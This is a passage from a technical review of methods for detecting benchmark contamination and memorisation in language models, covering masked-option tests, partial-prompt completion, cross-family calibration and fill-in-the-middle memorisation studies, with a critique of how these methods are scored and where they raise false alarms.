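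The web search probably missed a lot. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used Google to search for a sample of MMLU questions, had GPT-5 judge the results, and found 45% of the questions online. It also compared search services against human judgments on questions from several benchmarks. With Tavily, GPT-5 agreed with the humans 58% of the time, while answering "online" every time would have agreed 54% of the time. So 13.8% is a poor estimate of how much of MMLU is on the web, and Reddy and Karmakar call it a lower bound. But a better search would not show that the models memorised what it found, and the 72.5% figure has separate problems.

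### The wrong baseline for a guessable word

If we leave out DeepSeek-R1, the models restored 57% of the hidden words on average, and Reddy and Karmakar flagged 72% of the questions. The word test alone therefore accounts for about four fifths of the flags.

Reddy and Karmakar compare these scores with a random baseline of 0.002%. This is roughly the chance of picking the right word blindly from a vocabulary of 50,000, which is not how competent readers or language models fill a gap.

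The insulin question shows how much this matters. Its longest word is "produces", so the audit's rule would turn it into "Which organ in the human body ___ insulin?" Suppose that a good model that has never seen the question gives "produces" a probability of 60%, "secretes" 20% and "makes" 15%. Suppose also that a model that has memorised the question always restores the word, and that the tester starts out thinking that memorisation is as likely as not. After a correct fill, the probability of memorisation is

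1 / (1 + 0.00002) = 99.998%

if the alternative is a random word, but only

1 / (1 + 0.6) = 62.5%

if the alternative is a good guess. The same correct answer is almost conclusive in one case and a slight hint in the other. If the model always gives its most probable word, it will answer "produces" whether or not it has seen the question, and the correct fill is no evidence at all.

Not every word in MMLU is this easy to guess, and Reddy and Karmakar did not measure how many are. The nearest figure comes from the GPQA experiment by Ravichander and colleagues. Before being trained on the GPQA questions, GPT-3.5 restored 39% of the hidden words, which ChatGPT had chosen. GPT-3.5 is an older model, the questions were harder, and ChatGPT chose the words differently. Still, 39% is a much more plausible guessing rate for the audit than 0.002%, and it is not far below the 50% to 62% that the five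 models scored.

The rule for wrong options is lenient too. If the hidden option is "an increase in supply" and the model writes "an increase in demand", the question counts as contaminated because three of the four words match. Reddy and Karmakar put the random baseline for such matches at about 5%, but a model that copies the pattern of the visible options will match far more often. They don't report filtering out questions with formulaic options, which Deng and colleagues did in 2023.

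Reddy and Karmakar also point out that the web search and the hidden options put the four groups of subjects in the same order, which is science and technology, professional subjects, social sciences, then humanities. They take this as independent confirmation. But a standard textbook question is easier both to find online and to reconstruct, so the two methods could agree without any memorisation. The order could also easily have been different, since the web search found only 16 contaminated questions in the professional subjects and 12 in each of the last two groups.

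The exact matches on wrong options are the best evidence in the audit. Five of the models restored between 13% and 21% of the hidden wrong options word for word. They had probably memorized some of these, but without a guessing rate it is unclear how many. GPT-4o's score of 15.6% is also odd, because GPT-4 had scored 57% three years earlier on questions that Deng and colleagues had filtered to make guessing harder. The two studies used different prompts and selected questions differently, and the size of the gap suggests that these choices affect the score a great deal.

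### DeepSeek-R1's zeros

DeepSeek-R1 matched at least half of the words in 76.6% of the hidden options, far more than any other model, yet it restored no option or question word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar call this "distributed memorization". In their view, the model stored what the wrong options are about but not their exact wording.

They support this with a separate experiment in which they rewrote 100 other MMLU questions and measured how much accuracy dropped. DeepSeek-R1 answered 29.2% of the original questions correctly and 26.0% of the versions that described the main subject indirectly instead of naming it. They argue that accuracy dropped little because the model had never relied on the exact wording. However, random guessing would score 25% on questions with four options, so accuracy could not have dropped much even if the model had relied on the wording.

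A fault in the output format or the scoring would explain the zeros at least as well. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the scoring program compared the whole output with the hidden word, it would never find an exact match. If it also counted how many words of the hidden option appeared anywhere in the output, a long discussion of the question would often contain half of them. A length limit that cut off the reply before the final answer could have a similar effect, and would also explain why the model's accuracy was close to chance.

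The hidden words make this explanation more plausible. Even a model with no memory of MMLU should sometimes restore a word like "produces", so the way this model stores text does not easily explain its score of zero on 513 questions. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model, restored 60% of the words.

The audit's accuracy figures also look low for other models. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists MMLU scores of 88.0% for GPT-4o and 86.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, but in the rewriting experiment the two models got 58.8% and 77.1% on the original questions. Some of the difference could come from the choice of subjects, which included law and moral scenarios, and from the five solved examples that the models had in the higher-scoring test. The cause of DeepSeek-R1's zeros is still unsettled, but anyone with the model's full replies could probably find it by reading a few dozen.

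### What a model can infer from the answer options

To test how much the parts of a multiple-choice question reveal about one another, several studies remove the question itself, show a model only the answer options, and ask it to pick the correct one. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger did this with 12 models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025). All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where most questions have four options.

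A model that sees only the answer options could pick the right one by remembering the question, by exploiting a superficial cue, or by working out what the question must have been. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a superficial cue when the hidden question asked how to demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Given the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", it correctly picked the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model chose the glass bottle instead.

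More often, the models tried to guess the question from the answer options. *BenchMarker* gives the example of a list with Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model can infer that the question is about recycling and answer "soda can" without having seen the question. In the 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues read the models' written reasoning to find cases where a model tried this. When the model had chosen the correct option, its guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it had chosen a wrong option.

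Balepur and colleagues cannot rule out that the models had seen some of the questions. But none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, as one would expect if the models inferred the questions rather than recalled them. The written reasoning may also leave out part of how a model reached its answer, although it passed several checks of whether it supported that answer.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tests the role of memory more directly. The models see a question with four identical options, four empty ones, or none, and must give the letter of the correct answer. A model could do well only by remembering the letter from the benchmark. The results rule out memorisation as the explanation for the models' success when they see only the options. The test would not detect memorisation in a model whose developer had trained it on the questions with the options in a different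 order.

These studies show that a handful of options is often enough to reconstruct the topic and even the meaning of a question. They do not measure how often a model can restore the exact wording of a wrong option. In TS-Guessing, the model has the question, the correct answer and usually two wrong options, so it has a lot of information to guess from.

Testers could try to remove questions whose answers are easy to infer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed the legal multiple-choice questions that one model could answer from the options alone, but another model could still answer many of the rest that way. A filter for guessable wrong options would probably have the same problem, because a larger model may guess options that a smaller one cannot. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) also finds that larger models are better at exploiting the options.

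### Comparing with unseen questions

As with novels, testers need to know how often the model succeeds on material it cannot have seen. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, came close to measuring this for test questions. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 1,854 new questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. They then hid wrong options in these questions and in three public benchmarks, and tested the same two models and GPT-5.4.

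All three models restored far fewer options in the new questions than in the public ones. This is better evidence of contamination than any comparison with random words. But the models still restored a small share of the options that had never been published. Islam and colleagues suspect that some sets of options follow a pattern. If the visible options are 10%, 20% and 30%, for instance, 40% is a natural guess.

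The comparison is imperfect. To make exact matches meaningful, Islam and colleagues kept only numbers, mathematical expressions and options of up to five words, so they included some material that Deng and colleagues had excluded as too easy. The new questions also differ from the public ones in origin, difficulty and style. If the public benchmarks have more sets of evenly spaced numbers, the models would restore more of the public options without having seen them. Two of the three models had also helped to make the new questions, which could raise their scores on material that was meant to be unfamiliar.

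Zhao and colleagues found that some models, given only an MMLU question, wrote out all the options exactly as they appear in the benchmark. Given a question from the researchers' own rewritten benchmark, the models produced only guesses. Restoring a whole set of options is much harder to explain by inference than restoring one. However, Zhao and colleagues give only individual examples and do not report how often this happens. In their rewritten benchmark, they also replaced one option with "None of the other choices" in about half of the eligible questions, which makes an exact match less likely even if the model knew the original.

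A sound version of TS-Guessing would compare the model's results on the benchmark with its results on unseen questions of the same style. MMLU's questions come largely from exams for students, so a tester could take questions from similar exams set after the model's training data ended and discard any that repeat older ones. The two sets should match in subject and in the length and type of their options, and the prompt and scoring should be the same for both. Style matters here for the same reason as in completion tests, where *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) points out that a model can restore missing text in unseen items if the text follows a benchmark's house style.

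The tester should also avoid options with conventional wording, such as "spleen" in a list of organs. A wrong option of eight or ten words that describes a specific mistake is better, because a model that guesses the mistake would still be unlikely to phrase it the same way. The tester could also have several strong models each make many guesses at the hidden option, and drop any option that one of them produces for an unseen question of the same type.

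Suppose a model restored 47% of the hidden words in the 513 MMLU questions and 40% in a well-matched set of new ones. The difference of seven percentage points, or about 36 questions, would be some evidence that the model had memorised part of MMLU, but the tester would still not know which of the 241 correct fills came from memory.

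## Hiding the end of a test question

A tester can also hide the end of a question and check whether the model can restore it, a method called partial-prompt completion. The tester keeps the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the words (the prefix) and gives them to the model as raw text, without instructions or the markers that chat models expect around a user's message. The model continues the text by greedy decoding, and the tester compares the continuation with the real ending, using exact match or ROUGE-L.

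In one example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues cut off a problem from MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", which is exactly how the problem ends, and then correctly answered 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question, about the divisors of n. Many questions could begin this way, and nothing in the opening words suggests 2²⁴, so Qwen almost certainly recalled the problem.

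### Guided completions

In an early form of the method, described in *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first part of an example, told them which dataset and portion (training or test) it came from, and asked for the rest exactly as it appears there. They call this prompt a guided instruction. As a control, they asked for a completion without naming the dataset, which they call a general instruction.

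One example comes from WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. In the first sentence, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and "It waited at the top." The prompt includes this sentence and the information that the second sentence follows from it. With the guided instruction, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which exactly matches the second sentence in the dataset. It wrote a longer sentence about the cat and the chase when given the general instruction.

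Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain why a model does better when the prompt names the dataset. But a model can also infer the format from the name. WNLI's creators made the second sentence of each pair by replacing a pronoun in the first with a noun it might refer to. A model that knows this could replace "It" with "The cat" without having seen that pair in training.

They tested ten examples from each portion of seven datasets. Under their most successful rule, a portion counts as contaminated if GPT-4, acting as a judge, finds at least one exact match or two near-exact ones among the ten completions. Its verdicts agreed with those of human experts on all 14 portions when GPT-4 was the model being tested, and on 13 of 14 when it was GPT-3.5. The experts read the same completions and applied the same rule, so their agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognise a close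 match, but not that a close match means contamination.

The deliberate contamination experiment is better evidence. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 further on parts of three datasets, and it then reproduced at least one example from each. OpenAI had said that GPT-4's training data included the training portion of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the method flagged that too. Like the similar experiments on GPQA and MMLU, these tests show that the method can detect contamination, but without new examples for comparison, they can't establish how often it raises a false alarm.

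### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

Wu and colleagues tested several models on older benchmarks and on two sets of new problems, the 2025 edition of AIME (an American mathematics competition for school students) and a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, came out in 2024, before both new sets. The table gives the percentage of endings that it and Llama 3.1 8B restored exactly after each cut.

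| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 40 / 60 / 80% | Llama 3.1 8B, 40 / 60 / 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 39.2 / 54.6 / 65.8 | 0.6 / 3.8 / 17.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 16.7 / 20.0 / 56.7 | 0 / 0 / 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 / 0 / 16.7 | 0 / 0 / 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0 / 0 / 5.0 | 0 / 0 / 5.0 |

Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored more than half of the endings in MATH-500 and none in the two newer sets. Llama, a model of similar size, restored very few in any set. The 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME are especially useful to compare because they have the same format and rules. Qwen restored six of the 30 endings from 2024 and none from 2025. Although 30 problems is a small sample, the results together leave little doubt that Qwen had memorised a large part of MATH-500.

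Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama is a poor comparison because it answered only 1.6% of the *complete* problems correctly. The instruction-tuned version of Llama answered 43.6% of the complete problems correctly and 15.0% when given 60% of each. A capable model can evidently get some answers right without the end of the question, perhaps because the missing words add little or the answer is a small number it guesses by luck. Restoring the ending word for word is therefore better evidence of memory than giving the right answer.

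### Learning from wrong rewards

The finding mattered because of a puzzle in reinforcement learning. To improve a model's mathematics, developers have it attempt many problems, use a program to reward attempts with correct final answers, and train the model to make rewarded attempts more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with rewards that carried no useful information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 24.1 points with rewards for incorrect answers, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Whether the rewarded answers were correct seemed to matter surprisingly little.

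The explanation in *Spurious Rewards* is that training amplifies habits the model already has. The training method limits the percentage by which one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the ceiling would be 1.02, above the maximum possible probability of 1, so the limit never applies. As a result, even random rewards may favour what the model was already likely to write. One such habit in Qwen is reasoning in computer code, which became more frequent during training and tends to go with correct answers.

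Wu and colleagues argue that the model was already likely to write the correct answers because it had memorised them. They also found that, before any further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6% of the MATH-500 problems with the chat format and 72.2% without it. Much of the apparent gain from further training could therefore come from the model getting used to the chat format. That would explain why useless rewards help, but it wouldn't show whether the model recalls the answers or works them out.

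To separate memory from ability, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. Training on these problems steadily improved Qwen when the rewards were correct. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. However, the new problems also differ from competition problems in being long calculations with decimal answers, so the random and wrong-answer rewards could have failed for reasons other than the lack of contamination.

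In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same completion test to argue against them. They tested puzzles about newly defined operations, and neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama restored any of the endings exactly. Random rewards still raised Qwen's accuracy on these puzzles from 27.2% to 53.6%, while correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. They argue that useless rewards help when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the questions. A failure to restore endings is weak evidence that the puzzles were absent from the training data, but other studies also support their explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama models too.

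Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used freshly generated problems, which cannot have leaked. In their best run with random rewards, the score of an intermediate version of the open model OLMo 2 rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run was far from typical, since the average gain over the experiment's 16 runs was 4.5 points, but it shows that large gains are possible without leaked questions.

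Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, defend the contamination explanation for Qwen. After training with wrong rewards, the model assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text of the questions and answers together. They did not see this pattern in Llama or OLMo 2. Some of their other evidence is partly circular, because they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, treats the question as open. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but useless rewards can clearly help in other ways too. Either way, MATH-500 is a poor benchmark for finding out what Qwen2.5 learned from reinforcement learning.

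### The November 2026 audit

Researchers then began to include completion tests in proposals for standard practice. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used partial prompts to check benchmarks and argued that every study of this kind of training should screen for contamination. To use the test routinely, testers need to know how often it is wrong. Wu and colleagues had already found reason for caution, since both Qwen and Llama restored some endings from AIME 2025 when shown 80% of the problem.

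In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand measured these errors on seven models. They include two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, two newer Qwen3 models, and Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. The other two are R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math models on text written by its stronger model R1. Anand used the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026 as unseen problems. All seven models were released before AIME 2026. Qwen3 and Olmo 3 were released after AIME 2025, and similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the competition, so Anand also reports the AIME 2026 results separately.

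A continuation counted as an exact match if it began with the hidden ending, and the test flagged a question if the ROUGE-L score was at least 0.75. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) had used a similar threshold, but flagged a question only if several short continuations from different points in it all passed, which is much less likely to happen by luck than a single continuation passing.

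Before the main experiment, Anand registered four predictions for MATH-500 with a 60% cut:

- The test flags every model more often when few words are left, and Olmo 3 at least three times as often.
- Phrasing shared between problems explains at least 30% of the flags.
- No model exactly restores more than one of the 30 endings in AIME 2026.
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still has more flags than Olmo 3 after a correction for shared phrasing.

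The prediction about shared phrasing failed, and the other three held.

The test flagged problems more often when fewer words were hidden. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most eight hidden words, 22.8% of those with 9 to 14, 16.2% of those with 15 to 24, and 5.5% of those with 25 or more. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, it flagged no problems with 25 or more hidden words. Short endings are common in MATH-500. A 60% cut leaves at most eight words to restore in 36% of the problems, and an 80% cut does so in 73%. Endings this short accounted for 49% to 73% of all flags at the 60% cut, depending on the model.

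A model with imperfect memory of a problem will also restore five words more often than 30, so this pattern does not prove that the flags on short endings are false. The unseen problems do show that some flags are false.

With a 40% or 60% cut, no model exactly restored the ending of any AIME problem. At 60%, the ROUGE-L threshold flagged 2.1% of the AIME results across all seven models and 6.7% of those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With an 80% cut, the false-positive rate rose to 13.1% for ROUGE-L and 8.6% for exact match. On AIME 2026 alone, exact match flagged 6.2% of results at 80%, with at least one false positive for every model.

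### "Find m+n"

Answers in AIME must be whole numbers from 0 to 999. When the natural answer is a fraction, the writers call it m/n and ask for m+n, so many problems end in nearly the same words. An invented problem in this style has 35 words:

*A bag holds 7 red and 5 blue marbles. Ana draws three marbles without replacement. The probability that all three are red is m/n, where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m+n.*

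Cutting the question at the 80% mark hides "are relatively prime positive integers. Find m+n." Anyone who knows the competition could write that without having seen the problem, so an exact match here is no evidence that the model memorized it.

If the problem is cut at 60% of its length, the visible text stops at "The probability that all three are". The model then has to choose between "red" and "blue", and if it chooses "blue" it fails the exact match. But if it gets the standard ending right, 13 of the 14 hidden words match in order, which gives a ROUGE-L score of about 0.93. The test would flag the problem even though the model got the only informative word wrong. If the problem is cut at 40%, the visible text stops at "Ana draws three marbles without", and the model has to guess what the question will be.

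Stock phrases are common in training data too. Anand found "Express your answer as a common fraction" 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. To see how many flags such phrases explain, Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. If a continuation matched some of those endings about as well as its own problem's ending, the flag probably came from shared phrasing. Such phrasing explained only 21% of the 384 flags on MATH-500.

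Anand suggests that most of the other flags on short endings arise because the rest of the problem determines its ending. If a problem gives the three sides of a triangle and continues "What is the area of", the next words will probably be "the triangle", although most other problems end differently. The comparison with other endings can't distinguish this kind of inference from memory of the particular problem, so a different control is needed.

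### Comparing different families of models

Anand addressed this by giving the same problem to models from other families. If they also restore the ending, it is probably easy to guess. Anand kept a flag only if these models' median ROUGE-L score was below 0.5, and calls this cross-family calibration. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems flagged at the 60% cut before and after calibration. For comparison, the last two columns give the percentage of exact matches at the 80% cut.

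| Model | Flags | Flags after calibration | Exact at 80%, MATH-500 | Exact at 80%, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6 | 11.4 | 25.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 14.6 | 5.8 | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.8 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4 | 1.4 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
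| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0 | 1.6 | 11.0 | 11.7 |

At the 80% cut, Olmo 3 restored endings about as often in AIME as in MATH-500, so its 11% on MATH-500 is no evidence that it memorised anything. Calibration removes most of the flags for every model except Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for which half remain. Before calibration, the share of problems flagged for that model rises from 13.0% at the 40% cut to 35.8% at the 80% cut, but after calibration it stays between 9.8% and 12.0%. This suggests that calibration removes the endings that are easy to guess and leaves problems that Qwen2.5 remembers.

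Calibration can also discard real cases of memorisation. MATH-500 comes from a widely copied dataset, and if several model families had memorised the same problem, they would all restore its ending and the problem would no longer be flagged. The method therefore finds problems that one family has memorised much better than the others, and it probably undercounts memorised problems in a popular benchmark.

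### Contamination that the test can miss

DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that restored 54.6% of the MATH-500 endings exactly. In Anand's audit, the distilled version restored 2.6% from the same 60% cut. After calibration, the audit flagged at most 3.4% of the problems at any cut for either of the two distilled models. But the data behind R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still includes everything Alibaba trained the original model on, so a negative result about whether that data included MATH-500 is very probably wrong.

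It is less clear whether the hidden contamination still matters. The distilled model may have lost its memory of the problems along with the ability to recite them, or it may still benefit from having seen them. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) shows that the second possibility is realistic. Kocyigit and Yildirim added five copies of two benchmarks' test questions near the start of a long stretch of further training. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After a later round of training on similar tasks, without the leaked questions, the contaminated models were ahead again, usually by more than two percentage points. Neither of their methods was distillation. Anand also presents the R1-Distill results as consistent with a false negative, not as proof of one.

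Anand tried to check the flags for Olmo 3 against training data. Olmo 3's own data was not searchable, so Anand searched OLMo 2's data for 15-word passages from the middle of MATH-500 problems and found matches for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. Most of the matches were in collections of mathematical text, which Olmo 3's developers had cleaned of benchmark questions. The developers had not cleaned the general web text used in the first stage of training, so Anand also searched DCLM-baseline, a large public collection of web text.

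If memory explained the flags on Olmo 3, the test should flag problems found in the web text more often than others. It flagged 1 of the 28 problems whose passage appeared in the web text and 16 of the 163 whose passage appeared in neither collection. These numbers are small, and OLMo 2's data is only a stand-in for Olmo 3's, but they suggest that the flags mostly reflect easy endings. They cannot show how much memorisation the test misses, because nobody knows which problems were in Olmo 3's training data.

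Olmo 3's developers used a different check, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). They trained the base model with random rewards, saw no improvement on their benchmarks, and took this as a sign that they had successfully removed the test questions from its training data. The OLMo 2 results suggest that this check is weak, because random rewards improved that model's MATH-500 score little or not at all, even though much of the benchmark was in its training data.

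### Recommendations and limits

Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of a problem and using exact match instead of a ROUGE-L threshold. Testers should report flags by the number of hidden words or require at least 15 hidden words. They should also test new problems in the same style, compare several families of models, and treat a negative result as weak evidence.

Only 160 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 have at least 15 words left to hide when the text is cut 60% of the way through. Cutting at 40% would keep more problems, but models that have memorized them only partly would fail more often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct restored 8.8% of all MATH-500 endings exactly with the cut at 60% and 3.6% with the cut at 40%.

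The audit covers only mathematics, and 60 unseen problems are too few to measure a low false-positive rate for a single model. Zero exact matches out of 60 would not be surprising even if the true rate were 4%. This uncertainty hardly matters for a model that restores 54.6% of the endings, but the 3.0% that Qwen3-4B-Instruct restored could all be lucky guesses. AIME problems are also generally longer than those in MATH-500, so there are more words to restore, and the false-positive rate on short problems may be higher than the audit found.

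Anand did not test any base models, which have had no training to follow instructions and often recite more readily than finished models. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen3-8B restored 32.0% of the MATH-500 endings at the 60% cut, and the finished version restored 5.8%. A model that continues raw text more readily might also guess more endings it has never seen, but none of the six base models in these tests exactly restored an ending from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench at the same cut.

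## How the position of the gap and the type of model change the result

A completion test gives the model only the text before the gap. A name cloze also gives it the text after the gap, but some types of model use that text much better than others. A hidden span can therefore be easy for one model and hard for another, even if both trained on the same document the same number of times.

### Four kinds of model

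Suppose a tester hides "blue umbrella" in the sentence "Marta left the blue umbrella on the tram." The prefix ("Marta left the") is *a*, the suffix ("on the tram") is *b*, and the tokens of the hidden span are h₁, h₂, … hₙ.

A left-to-right model continues the prefix without access to the words "on the tram". The probability that it restores the span, P(h | a), is still the product of the span's token probabilities.

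A chat model also writes from left to right, but its prompt contains an instruction *q* and the whole passage, with a symbol in place of the missing words. It processes the suffix before it writes the fill, so every factor also depends on *q* and *b*:

P(h | q, a, b) = P(h₁ | q, a, b) × … × P(hₙ | q, a, b, h₁ … hₙ₋₁).

A fill-in-the-middle model receives the prefix and suffix in a format it has met in training. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, cut training documents at two random places, moved the middle part to the end, and put a special marker before each part. A model trained on these documents learns to write the middle after reading both sides, and to produce an end marker when its text joins up with the suffix. Its probability is

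P(h | a, b) = P(h₁ | a, b) × … × P(hₙ | a, b, h₁ … hₙ₋₁),

with the markers taking the place of the instruction. The team tried this on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Rearranging half of the training documents did not make the models any worse at predicting ordinary text.

Models for code are commonly trained this way because programmers often need to insert code in the middle of a file. *Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) used gap-filling to test whether a model had trained on particular programs. The researchers hid variable names, comments and other elements one at a time, and trained a classifier on the share of each kind that the model restored. The classifier judged whether programs were in the training data with 84% accuracy, compared with 48% for NiCad, a standard tool for finding copied code. The researchers preferred this format to a name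 cloze because the answers in a name cloze depend on how the tester words the instruction. Copying an answer from the visible text is especially likely in code, because a variable name usually appears several times. If a tester hides the "c" in "c = a + b" and the next line is "return c", the model can copy the answer from that line.

A diffusion language model starts with a mask symbol in every hidden position and replaces the masks over several steps. LLaDA, the model introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), predicts all the masked tokens at once, using the visible text on both sides. It then keeps some of its predictions, usually the most probable ones, masks the rest again and repeats. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, write the probability of restoring the whole span as

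P(h | a, b) = ∏ₖ ∏ᵢ P(hᵢ | Vₖ),

where Vₖ is the text visible before step *k* and *i* runs over the positions that the model restores in that step. The order can change from run to run, so they average the result over several runs.

The number of steps matters because the model chooses the tokens within a step independently. Suppose the hidden words are "blue umbrella", and the model gives "blue umbrella" and "black suitcase" a probability of 0.5 each. If it samples both words in one step, it writes "blue umbrella" 25% of the time and may also write "blue suitcase". If it restores one word per step, choosing "blue" makes "umbrella" certain, so it writes the correct words 50% of the time.

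### Using the suffix with a left-to-right model

A left-to-right model cannot read the suffix before it writes, but a tester can use it to calculate how well a proposed fill leads into the suffix. By Bayes' rule,

P(h | a, b) = P(h | a) × P(b | a, h) / Σ P(h′ | a) × P(b | a, h′),

where the sum runs over all possible fills h′.

Suppose that after "Marta left the" the model gives "house" a probability of 0.1 and "blue umbrella" 0.0002, so "house" is 500 times as likely from the prefix alone. Suppose the next words, "on the tram", have a probability of 0.000001 after "Marta left the house" and 0.001 after "Marta left the blue umbrella". Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0000001 for "house" and 0.0000002 for "blue umbrella", so "blue umbrella" is twice as likely when the words after the gap are included.

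Calculating the sum takes a lot of computation, because even for a single token the tester would have to try every entry in a vocabulary of up to 128,000. *Infilling Score* (Raoof, Rout and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing the true token only with the one to which the model gives the highest probability after the prefix. The sum is the same for both tokens and cancels out, so two runs of the model per token are enough.

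They tested this on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia excerpts, and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. On excerpts of 32 tokens, their score averaged an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the best method that looks only at preceding text. The gain is small, and WikiMIA shares BookMIA's weakness that its members are older than its non-members. Still, the method shows that left-to-right models can use text on both sides of a gap when the tester has access to their probabilities.

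### The matched models of 2026

Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two models from scratch to find out how fill-in-the-middle training affects memorisation. Both models have 3 billion parameters and the Llama 3.2 architecture, and both were trained on about 103 billion tokens, roughly 95% from the web and 5% from Project Gutenberg. One model received all its text in the normal order. For the other, the researchers rearranged half of the web documents and all of the Gutenberg excerpts.

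The excerpts were 4,096 tokens long and came in 12 groups of 2,810. One group appeared once in the training data, another twice, and so on up to 128 times. Before training, the researchers used a model trained only on the web text to remove excerpts it already seemed to have learned and to make the groups equally predictable. They cut the copies of each excerpt at different places, so the fill-in-the-middle model rarely had to restore the same span twice.

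The two models performed almost equally on eight standard tests. Some of these tests are too hard to be very informative for models this small, since both scored about 24% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. But the models were also close on easier tests, such as a set of questions about everyday physical tasks (69.8% and 70.4%).

The first experiment gave both models the same 100-token prefixes and no suffix. It covered ten places in every excerpt, or about 337,000 windows. A window counted as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the next 32 tokens exactly. To reach that threshold, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 81% on average.

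The left-to-right model extracted 3,279 windows and the fill-in-the-middle model 2,230, both below 1% of the total. But the fill-in-the-middle model extracted more windows in the group with 128 repetitions. It was also slightly better at partial matches, with an average ROUGE-L of 0.198 against 0.190. When the researchers varied the length of the hidden span from 20 to 50 tokens, the left-to-right model did comparatively better on longer spans.

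Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that this comes from how each model is trained on the repeated text. The left-to-right model always predicts an excerpt from the same preceding words, which makes some long continuations very probable. The other model predicts it from a different arrangement of words each time, so it learns many short stretches fairly well but needs more repetitions to produce a long one.

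Models may extract some windows with little reliance on memory. In one window from a table of colours, the prefix ends with the numbers 0 to 4, and the hidden span continues the count up to 13. Only the fill-in-the-middle model extracted it. Counting is at least as plausible an explanation as recall, although the left-to-right model gave the span a probability of only 0.02%.

### Prefix against suffix

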